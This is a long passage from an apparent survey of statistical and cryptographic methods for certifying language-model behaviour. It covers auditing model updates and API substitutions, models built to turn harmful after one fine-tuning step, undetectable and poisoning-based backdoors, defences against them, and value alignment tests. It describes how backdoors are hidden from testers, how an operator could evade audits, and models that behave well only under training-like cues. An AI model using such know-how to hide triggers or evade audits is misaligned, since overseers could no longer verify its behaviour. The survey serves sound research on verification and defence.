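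4. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far, to make it better at telling the versions apart, and repeat.

The distance between the versions is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all allowed φ. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is therefore at most (1 + epsilon)/e^epsilon, which is never more than 1. The tester cannot expect to gain, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most alpha however long the audit runs, as in the earlier betting test.

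Suppose the old version gives toxic answers to 5% of prompts and the new one to 10%, independently. With a tolerance of zero, the best bet multiplies the money by 1.36 when only the new answer is toxic and by 0.64 when only the old one is. The money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 330 prompts. A real audit takes longer because φ has to learn the bet.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten checkpoints of each along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in even the Llama 3 8B checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

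To choose a tolerance, they measured the effect of a change that an auditor might accept. In one experiment, this was a change in sampling settings, which moved Llama 3's toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test still flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks such as coding and translation. Fine-tuning had made the model more toxic. In another experiment, they set the tolerance to the change in translation quality caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test then detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly every trial after 100 prompts.

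They also argue that an ideal version of the test eventually detects any change larger than the tolerance. This is true when the tolerance is zero, but not in general. In the example with 5% and 10% toxicity, the distance is almost 0.05. If the tolerance is 0.02, dividing by e^epsilon reduces the tester's wealth by about 2% per prompt, while the best bet typically increases it by only 0.9%. The test will probably never detect this change, although it is more than twice the tolerance.

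The test is also not designed to find isolated changes such as hidden triggers. Because it compares only the overall distributions of scores, it cannot detect a new version that is toxic just as often but on different prompts.

An apparent change can come from the judge instead of the model. Scoring both versions' answers with the same judge at the same time, instead of comparing this month's scores with last month's, reduces this risk. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to distinguish these two causes. It also found that a common practice, repeating an ordinary statistical test after every observation without correction, raised false alarms in 67% of unchanged streams of results on one dataset and 75% on another.

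### Checking which model a service runs

Many companies use models through online services, whose operators may compress or modify a model without telling anyone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with answers from the original weights. Their null hypothesis is that both come from exactly the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

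(average similarity of two original answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one of each).

Drawing both samples from the original model many times shows how large the test statistic can get by chance. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or watermarking. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models.

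Two different models can have an MMD of zero. Suppose one model answers "stop smoking" or "start exercising" with equal probability, and another answers "start smoking" or "stop exercising" with equal probability. The models never give the same advice, but they use the same words equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero.

Other tests use different statistics and need different access:

| Test | What it compares | What it needs |
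|---|---|---|
| MMD on text | Tokens or characters at each position | Several answers per prompt from both models |
| Rank test | Where the service's answer ranks among the original model's answers | One answer per prompt from the service, and a local copy of the original |
| Log-probability tracking | The probabilities of one output token | A service that reveals these probabilities |
| Border inputs | Output tokens on prompts where two tokens almost tie | Short outputs at a low temperature |
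| MMD on actions | How often an agent chooses each tool or option | The agent's choices |

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces the rank test and acknowledges that nobody has tried it against an operator who knows how the audit works. Such an operator could route any prompts it suspects are part of the audit to the genuine model. *DiFR* (2025) says that the rank test typically draws 100 answers from the local copy for each answer from the service.

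*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the log probabilities of one-token replies to one-token prompts can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets similar accuracy without the probabilities by finding border inputs, where a tiny change in the model can alter which token the model outputs. This method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method. *AgentProv* (2026) uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to detect changes in an agent's choice of tools, which a test of its prose might miss.

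A very sensitive test can flag harmless changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same model can look different when it runs on different software. A test can also miss real changes. In the same paper, the MMD test had less than a 20% chance of detecting compression in smaller models.

### Failing to find a difference

In all these tests, alpha limits only the chance of reporting a change when the model has not changed. A certificate has to limit the chance of missing a real change. A tester who asks very few questions will almost never find a difference. For example, if both versions pass all 100 requests in a test, the new version could still fail 3% of the time.

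An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first declares a margin, m, and the null hypothesis is that the two versions' scores differ by at least m. The tester usually runs two one-sided tests, each with an error probability of alpha. One is used to rule out that the new version is worse by m or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by m or more. The tester certifies equivalence only if both possibilities are ruled out. With an alpha of 5%, this requires a 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and m.

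Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions this takes when both versions answer the same ones. If d is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, the formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m².

On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, d is typically 14% for a compressed model and its original. A margin of 2 percentage points then requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656.

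These numbers are meant to give two equally accurate versions an 80% chance of passing. But the two versions have to pass both one-sided tests, and with 2,164 questions they do so only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance requires about 3,000 questions. Singh's figure is right when only one direction matters, which is often the case for safety because the developer only needs to show that the new version is not much worse.

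Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a margin declared in advance. Two versions of a model can have equivalent failure rates and still fail on different requests. For example, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but on nearly 18% of the problems only one of them was right.

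### How much of a failure rate carries over

The total variation bound given earlier for a change in the inputs also works for a change in the outputs. It applies to each request separately, and so to the average. If the distance between the two versions' distributions of answers averages at most epsilon over the named distribution of requests, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + epsilon.

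No better limit is possible without more information, because all the changed answers might be failures. If epsilon is an upper bound from a sample, its error probability adds to that of the old certificate. The limit holds only if the judge and the distribution of requests stay the same.

This bound carries every failure-rate certificate over to the changed model, whatever property the certificate covers. But epsilon is hard to estimate because long answers almost never repeat, so even two samples from the same model may have no answers in common. MMD can't replace epsilon, because in the smoking example MMD is zero while the total variation distance is 1, the maximum possible.

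A developer who can compute each version's probability of writing a whole answer has a better option. They can draw answers from the old version and average

max(0, 1 − new probability / old probability).

This quantity lies between 0 and 1, and its average equals the total variation distance. By the formula for estimating a failure rate, 18,445 answers to independently drawn requests are enough to estimate that distance to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence.

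The true distance may still be too large to be useful. If the versions differ by 0.1% at each token, the distance over 500 tokens can reach 39%, even if the new version is just as safe. To certify a single failure rate, it is usually simpler to test the new version from scratch.

### Updates that have not happened yet

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that black-box tests can certify nothing about how a model will behave after an update, because two networks can compute the same outputs but learn differently.

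Suppose the last part of a network multiplies its input by two weights, which are 1 and 1 in one version and 10 and 0.1 in another. Both versions return the input unchanged, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Both then take one training step of size 0.01 on an example where the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the other. In the first version, both weights become 1.01, so it multiplies inputs by 1.02. In the second, 0.1 becomes 0.2 and 10 barely changes, so it multiplies them by 2. If the weights had been 100 and 0.01, it would multiply them by 101 after the same step.

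The general construction replaces the last two layers' weight matrices, W₂ and W₁, with W₂A and A⁻¹W₁, where A is any invertible matrix. This leaves their product, and therefore every output, unchanged. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for a given update and a forbidden answer to some input, some A makes the network give that answer after one step. If the layer between the two matrices has h units, a single A can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers at once.

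The proof assumes that the two layers are linear, that only they change, and that training minimises squared error, though Bakman and colleagues say it extends to other error measures. The model must make some error on the update data, or it would have nothing to learn. Further conditions rule out coincidences, such as an update unrelated to the forbidden input. The theorem shows that for each such update, some model is fragile under it, but because A depends on the update, it does not show that any one model is fragile under every update.

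This is enough to make a black-box certificate useless. A fragile model and its robust twin give the same results on every test, so any procedure that certifies the fragile one at most 5% of the time certifies the robust one just as rarely. Even testing every possible input does not help.

Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to refuse harmful requests, but to comply after one training step on 32 harmless examples. The version of Llama 3.2 3B trained this way gave safe responses to 95% of AdvBench's harmful requests before the step and 9% after it, while the ordinary model stayed at 97%. After 200 steps, the altered model's rate was still 19%. A single step on maths problems, which were much less like the examples used to build the altered model, lowered its rate only from 95% to 92%.

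They built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. In *LLM misalignment can be one gradient step away*, a blog post about the work, Bakman says he considers it unlikely that ordinary training would. The result is therefore most worrying for someone who downloads a model from a stranger and fine-tunes it. Milder damage is more common, and the paper cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

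### Restrictions that restore a guarantee

Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after the update. The simplest restriction is to forbid the developer from releasing an updated model until it passes a new test.

If many customers will fine-tune the model, the tester can instead specify a distribution of updates. In each trial, the tester draws a fine-tuning dataset at random, updates a fresh copy of the model on it and sends that copy one random request. If 299 trials produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate, averaged over such updates, is below 1%. This requires 299 rounds of fine-tuning and does not cover a customer who chooses data to break the model. A few updates could also make the model fail often without raising the average above 1%.

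Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, restrict the weights instead. They compute a region around the current weights in which every setting meets a requirement. If an update leaves the region, they move the weights to the nearest point inside it. This works for any training data and training method.

In the simplest case the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. A program passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to find limits on its outputs. Suppose the two-weight network's output may change by at most 1%, and only the second weight can move. That weight can then move by up to 0.01 in the version with weights of 1 and 1, but by only 0.001 in the version with 10 and 0.1. The step that doubled the output would therefore fall outside the box.

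The tester still has to sample requests to show that the requirement holds across a distribution. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a general inequality that adds a margin of about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 requests at 95% confidence. For rare failures, the tester can get a tighter bound by counting a request as a failure if any setting in the box might fail on it. If none of 299 requests counts as a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that every setting in the box has a failure rate below 1%, provided that the tester fixed the box before drawing the requests.

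The method requires access to the weights, and the ranges it computes become looser as networks get deeper. In a deep network, the early layers may be almost frozen, which leaves little room for useful learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of images, hate speech and reviews, and *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends it to policies trained by reinforcement learning. A chatbot that writes long answers would be much harder to certify this way, because the program would have to bound the effect of every allowed weight change on every token.

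## Rules without exceptions and hidden triggers

A model that passes every test can still fail later, even if nobody changes it. The certificates described so far allow some failures, but many of the rules developers care about most, such as "the assistant never gives anyone bomb-making instructions", allow none. A single failure disproves such a rule, but passing every test can prove it only in special circumstances.

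### Why clean tests do not add up to "never"

The argument against certifying "never" has three premises:

1. The tester makes far fewer queries than there are possible inputs.
2. The model could be any member of some class, and the class is rich enough to include models that fail on only a few inputs.
3. Nothing the tester knows links the answers on tested inputs to the answers on the rest.

Suppose the tester makes T queries and there are N possible inputs. However the tester chooses the queries, at least one input has a probability of at most T/N of being queried when the model is perfect. By the second and third premises, the model being tested might fail on that input and nowhere else. It would then pass almost exactly as often as a perfect model. With a billion queries and 10⁸⁰ possible inputs, their chances of passing differ by at most one in 10⁷¹, so any procedure that rarely certifies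 the faulty model also rarely certifies the perfect one.

This argument does not apply to a three-digit lock because the tester can try every combination, so the first premise is false. For a chatbot, the second and third premises are the ones worth examining.

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so it is strictly false of nearly all of them that they never give a dangerous answer. A more sensible rule would limit the chance of a dangerous answer to, for example, one in a million for every request. Checking this rule for even one request would take about three million answers, none of them dangerous, and the rule covers all requests. The proofs below avoid this complication by using models that always give the same answer to the same input.

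### Two million failures among 64-bit inputs

Wu and colleagues count how many queries a hidden exception can survive. In Wu and colleagues' setting, a model takes a string of n bits and either fails on it or does not. The tester wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. They prove that no tester making T queries can do this with a success probability of two thirds on every model in the class if

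T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/4.

For 64-bit inputs, which have room for only eight characters of plain text, and an M of one million, this rules out any tester that makes up to about 2.3 trillion queries. The proof has five steps:

1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, give the tester a perfect model. If it lands tails, give the tester a model that fails on a block of 2,000,001 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, and works everywhere else.
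2. Take a tester with a fixed strategy, which may choose each query in response to earlier answers. While all the answers are clean, each one determines the next query. So there is a single list of inputs that the tester will go through if it never meets a failure.
3. Each input on the list has a chance of about 2,000,001/2⁶⁴ of lying in the block. Adding this up over 2.3 trillion inputs gives about a quarter. When the coin lands tails, the tester therefore misses the block about three quarters of the time or more.
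4. After an entirely clean run, the tester has to give the same estimate in both cases. If the estimate is above one million, it is off by more than a million whenever the model is perfect, which is half the time. If it is one million or less, it is off by more than a million whenever the tester missed the block, which happens with probability ½ × ¾, or three eighths.
5. Either way, the tester fails at least three eighths of the time, which is more than a third. A tester that makes random choices is a mixture of fixed strategies, so its average is no better, and there must be some model on which it fails at least that often.

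Even a very limited class of models can contain these. A circuit can recognise the block by comparing each input with the block's first and last inputs, which takes only a few logic gates per bit. A tester can therefore make vastly more queries than there are bits in the model's full description and still miss the block. Each clean answer rules out at most about two million of the 18 quintillion places where the block could start.

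Two million failures among 2⁶⁴ inputs is a failure rate of about one in nine trillion. By the zero-failure bound, 28 trillion random tests without a failure would certify, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below this. The theorem is therefore compatible with failure-rate certificates. It shows that when failures could be anywhere, even the best choice of queries reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of 12 at most, compared with random sampling. It also shows that certifying a very low failure rate does not establish that there are no failures. To tell a perfect model from one with a single failure, a tester would need more than a quarter of all 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take 146 years at a billion queries a second.

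Wu and colleagues prove this for circuits and expect similar results for neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### When a few tests are enough

The size of the class does not explain why the block is so hard to find. Wu and colleagues contrast this class with the parity functions, the linear functions from the linearity test. Suppose the tester knows that the model fails exactly when an odd number of the bits in some set of positions, possibly empty, are 1. There are 2⁶⁴ such parity rules, slightly more than there are places for the block.

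If the set is empty, the model never fails. Any other parity rule makes it fail on exactly half of all inputs, so each random test has a 50% chance of revealing a failure. Five clean tests therefore certify that the model never fails with an alpha of about 3%, and twenty lower alpha to about one in a million.

What matters is the smallest share of inputs on which a faulty model in the class can fail. If that share is g, about ln(1/alpha)/g clean random tests certify that there are no failures at all. With every 64-bit input equally likely and an alpha of 5%, this gives:

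| What the tester knows about a faulty model | Smallest failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| It fails according to a parity rule | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| At most ten yes-or-no questions about single bits determine whether it fails | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| It fails on a block of 2,000,001 inputs | 1 in 9.2 trillion | 28 trillion |
| It may fail on only one input | 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 55 quintillion |

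The last figure is three times the number of possible inputs, so it would be quicker to try them all.

The tester has to know from outside the tests that the model is exactly a parity rule. Five clean results mean very little if it might contain a hidden block instead. The linearity test can't establish that the rule is exact, because it shows only that a function is close to a parity rule, and a perfect model with a hidden block is extremely close to one. For a neural network, this knowledge would have to come from its weights or from how somebody built it, and nobody has it for a chatbot.

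### Soundness, completeness and tractability

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues for a broader impossibility, that a procedure for labelling systems aligned or unaligned can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one certifies every aligned system. A tractable one finishes in a time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

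A verification method can easily have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. A solver that works through every case is sound and complete but may take exponentially long. A method that proves safety over a limited region of inputs is sound and fast but cannot certify anything beyond that region. Approving every system is fast and complete but not sound.

Two theorems are meant to rule out having all three. The first concerns computation. Checking a rule over all inputs is NP-hard for ordinary feedforward networks, so no fast method works for every network unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute.

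Rice's theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A deployed language model has a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and a program could in principle check them all. Agarwal concedes this and relies on NP-hardness for such models. But NP-hardness concerns the networks that are hardest to check as size grows, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to check.

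The second theorem, which concerns evidence, nearly restates one of its own assumptions. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on that set although only one of them is aligned. No finite test can then always give the right verdict. But the parity example shows that the assumption fails for some classes of model. Wu and colleagues' theorem is more informative because they start from a specific class and derive how many queries are too few.

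In Agarwal's example, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. It counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. A classifier with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. Their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so, as Agarwal points out, queries outside this interval cannot tell them apart.

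But the tester knows the definition of alignment and can query 0.05, where the aligned classifier outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. This query gives the right verdict for every classifier in the family except the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05, and changing the definition to "below 0.05" would remove that exception. With that definition, a single query is sound, complete and tractable. In Agarwal's lower bound for this family, the limit moves from 0.05 to an inconvenient value after the tester has chosen the queries, which avoids the problem.

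The proof also assumes that the procedure has access only to outputs, although Agarwal's definitions give it the system itself. A procedure that could read the threshold would need no queries. And the example defines alignment as a failure rate of at most 5%, the kind of claim that sampling supports best. Even a tester using random inputs could tell the two classifiers apart with about 1,300 of them and a 5% chance of error in each direction.

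Agarwal illustrates the trilemma with a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method, could certify 49% of the region where the network should behave safely, but not 64% or more. This mostly shows that the method's bounds are loose, since an exact solver could handle a network this small.

The three terms are still useful for describing what a certificate gives up. A certificate with an alpha of 5% is not strictly sound, and one that covers a single distribution makes no claim about inputs outside it. Neither limitation is a defect if the certificate states it.

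### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A hidden block of failures is difficult to find because it is small. Cryptography can hide failures that lie close to every ordinary input.

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on thousands of past applications and finds it accurate. But the contractor has kept a secret key for altering any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model reverses its decision. The contractor can use this key to sell approvals.

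*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially, can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one with a probability noticeably better than guessing.

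In the weaker version of the definition, black-box undetectability, the inspector can only query the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

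White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the inspector also sees the weights, architecture and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other makes a similar assumption about sparse PCA, a statistical problem. In both cases, the contractor can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and needs to control only the random numbers, so reviewing the code and data would not reveal anything wrong.

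This defeats certificates in the same way as the fragile twins in the discussion of model updates, except that here a tester who could run exponentially many tests might still tell the models apart.

Later work has both weakened and strengthened the white-box result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the key to the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, since anyone can efficiently find even better manipulations without it. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and stays hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. If the network's first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance limits how much better than guessing any inspector can do at telling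 the two apart.

The owner of this key can change an input substantially while hardly changing the network's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe work from 2024 that extends white-box backdoors to some language models. That work relies on cryptographic methods that are far from practical, and even its models without backdoors must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

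### Would a trained model look like this?

Someone deliberately built each of these models to hide something. The proofs show that tests cannot rule such models out, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce them. The main worry, as with the fragile models, is therefore a model from a stranger.

Many attackers cannot choose a model's weights but can slip examples into its training data, a technique called poisoning. Kaneko (2026) asks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* whether poisoning is enough to install a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. The rule determines which inputs set off the bad behaviour, and it affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

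The proof is that if training on those examples installs the rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules of the same form, each depending on a secret. In the first rule, the secret was a single position in the input, and the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Learning the second rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

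The result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the weights does not provide them. If the trigger is a password of 20 random letters, anyone who sees a few triggering requests will spot it immediately, but a tester without examples would have to search about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red-teaming or from investigating incidents, though an incident may mean that the backdoor has already done harm. The proof also excludes attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as the contractor does.

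### Does an exception matter if nobody can find it?

If users sent random 64-bit strings to the model with two million failures, a billion uses would have about a one-in-9,000 chance of including a failure. For most purposes, that risk is negligible. When inputs are drawn at random from the distribution the tester sampled, people don't need a claim that holds for every possible input.

Attackers with no inside information face the same search as the tester, so if the best testers cannot find a failure with trillions of queries, an attacker with a similar number of queries probably can't either. If the contractor lost the key to a black-box undetectable backdoor, the backdoor would be harmless, since nobody could feasibly find an input that triggers it.

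But an exception that is rare in testing can be common in use for three reasons. Someone may know the secret trigger. Someone may find a failure by luck and publish it, after which anyone can repeat it. Or the trigger may be an ordinary feature of the world that the tests happen to lack, like the snow in the self-driving car example, or a cue that a model acting strategically uses to recognise real use. Before dismissing an untested exception, a developer therefore needs a reason to believe that nothing in deployment will lead to it, even if it makes up a tiny share of all possible strings.

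### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence can neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed one such defence in 2022, based on randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. It neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, with little loss of accuracy if the right answers vary smoothly. However, an attacker who knows how much noise will be added can design a backdoor that relies on larger changes and so survives the smoothing.

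Further training does not reliably remove a hidden trigger either. The same 2022 paper shows how to convert any network into a slightly deeper one that computes the same function but whose weights do not change under gradient descent. Such networks are the opposite extreme from the models that turned harmful after one training step.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods with a stronger guarantee. The defender receives a model that is accurate on average but may contain any backdoor. A method is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender received, so a backdoor hidden in the details of one model cannot carry over to the output. The defender can check the model's accuracy with ordinary random tests. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the correct answers have a simple structure that the attacker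 does not control.

One method applies when the inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parity rules, with each rule scored as +1 or −1. Suppose the right answers come from a function whose weights are all either zero or at least 0.3 in size, and the supplied model is wrong on at most one input in 1,600. The defender then proceeds as follows:

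1. The model is so accurate that each of its weights must be within 0.1 of the true one. Weights that are really at least 0.3 therefore appear as at least 0.2, and weights that are really zero appear as at most 0.1.
2. By querying the model, the defender finds all the parity rules with large weights. An algorithm from 1989 by Goldreich and Levin does this efficiently, without going through every rule.
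3. The defender discards the model, estimates the weights of those rules again from fresh examples with trustworthy labels, and builds a new model from them.

The attacker cannot influence which rules are on the list without making the model noticeably inaccurate, and has no influence on the new weights, so nothing of the backdoor is left. For some classes of function, this method is also much faster than the best known way to learn from examples alone.

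A second method cleans one prediction at a time when the right answer is a linear function of n numbers. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is therefore very probably right on both. The defender extrapolates from these two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median. As in self-correction, the defender never queries the model on the suspicious input. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it queries points close to the input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with almost no loss of average accuracy.

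However, small errors grow as the defender extends the line. For a prediction to be accurate to within 1 unit, the supplied model must be accurate to within 1/(20n) of a unit on most inputs, or 1/20,000 when n is 1,000. A refined version reduces this growth only a little, but it prevents the attacker from pushing any prediction systematically up or down. For polynomials of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ.

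Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some such structure is necessary. If the right answers follow no pattern, the answer to one input doesn't help predict the answer to another, and the defender can do no better than store the answers in a table. Querying the suspect model then gives no real advantage over collecting new examples and training from scratch. The methods above also need inputs that are uniformly distributed over a known domain. Nobody can describe the right answers to a chatbot's requests as a linear function or a short sum of parity rules, so for chatbots the results are so far only a proof of principle.

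### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to clean the model if it can recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance draws one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
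3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share epsilon of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The random draw of the trigger in the second step makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the original and altered functions look identical to the defender.

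With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost always if and only if epsilon is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To win, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

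For example, suppose a filter blocks a request when a weighted total of 99 warning signs passes a threshold. The class of such filters has VC dimension 100. If the attacker may alter one input in a million, the defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs. At least 80% of these samples will contain no altered input, so most of the votes reflect the original filter. By the proof, the defender then has at least a 99.8% chance of winning.

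Unlike in ordinary testing, rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way, because they contaminate fewer samples. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows at least as fast as its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change the model's output on far fewer than one input in a billion.

The defender must also be able to do the computation. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect it. This covers the filters above. But for general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because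 the evidence is sufficient.

Defence can also take far less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and all inputs are equally likely. Fewer than one input in 1,000 will then need 20 tests or more. If an attacker alters the tree so that it differs from the original on at most one input in a trillion, the two trees together must make at least 40 tests on the trigger to single out so few inputs. The original almost certainly makes fewer than 20, so the altered tree must make more than 20. The defender can therefore run the tree once, count the tests, and raise the alarm if there are 20 or more.

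This defence looks at how the model reached its answer, which no amount of input–output testing would reveal. Christiano and colleagues consider such defences the most promising for their underlying concern, a model that learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. Their guarantees do not directly apply to that case, because the cues would come from the model's own training instead of a random draw. A defence based on retraining also has a particular weakness there, since a similar training process produced the problem. Christiano and colleagues have few examples of defences that inspect a model's workings, and none yet for a large neural network.

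## Inferring goals from behaviour

Someone who knew a model's goals could predict its behaviour in untested situations, including when nobody is watching. A certificate about failures on a specified distribution does not support such predictions. But under strong assumptions, a few questions can establish that an agent's goals are good enough.

### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot. They describe goals with a reward function, which gives every state of the robot's surroundings a score. The value of a policy (the robot's rule for choosing actions) from a given state is the total score it will collect on average, with later scores counting for less. If R is the human's reward function, a robot is aligned to within a tolerance epsilon when, from every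 state,

(highest possible value under R) − (value of the robot's policy under R) ≤ epsilon.

This definition concerns only what the robot does. A short test becomes possible if the tester also makes two assumptions about why the robot acts as it does. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are best under some reward function R′ of its own. The second is that R and R′ are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the number of flower beds crossed. The aligned reward set contains every R′ whose optimal policies are all optimal under R too. A rational robot with a reward function in this set is exactly aligned, even if R′ is very different from R.

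Suppose a robot at a garden gate can stay there, walk to the house over six paving stones, or take a short cut over two stones and a flower bed. Its owner scores reaching the house at 50, each stone at −1 and the flower bed at −50. The three options are worth 0, 44 and −2, so the robot should go the long way. If the robot's own scores are h for the house, −s for each stone and −f for the flower bed, it will reliably do so exactly when

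h − 6s > 0 and f > 4s.

The first condition makes the long way better than staying, and the second makes it better than the short cut. A robot with h = 7, s = 1 and f = 5 meets both, although its scores are very different from the owner's. If f were 3, it would trample the flowers. A robot that scores everything at zero also fails, because it is indifferent and might do anything.

The tester therefore only needs to ask whether the robot prefers the long way to staying and whether it prefers the long way to the short cut. Given the assumptions, right answers to both questions show with zero probability of error that the robot is aligned.

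In a larger environment, each choice between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality like these, but most of them follow from the others. Brown and colleagues remove the redundant ones before writing the test. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must reach a green square without entering the water. Two questions about preferences between routes are again enough.

They also prove that two queries can verify a robot for an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward function. The tester rescales the owner's scores so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1, then builds two test environments. In each, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state or the worst. If the owner scores a state at 0.6 and the permitted error is 0.05, the robot should stay in the environment where the gamble has a 55%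 chance of reaching the best state, and gamble in the one where the chance is 65%. A rational robot that does both must score that state between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment sets the odds separately for each state, so the same two environments can check every state.

The figure of two queries is a little misleading, because each query asks for the robot's whole policy, which means a million decisions if there are a million states. The permitted error also has to shrink as the robot gives more weight to the distant future. And the proof leaves out a robot that is indifferent between all states, which could give the right answers by luck.

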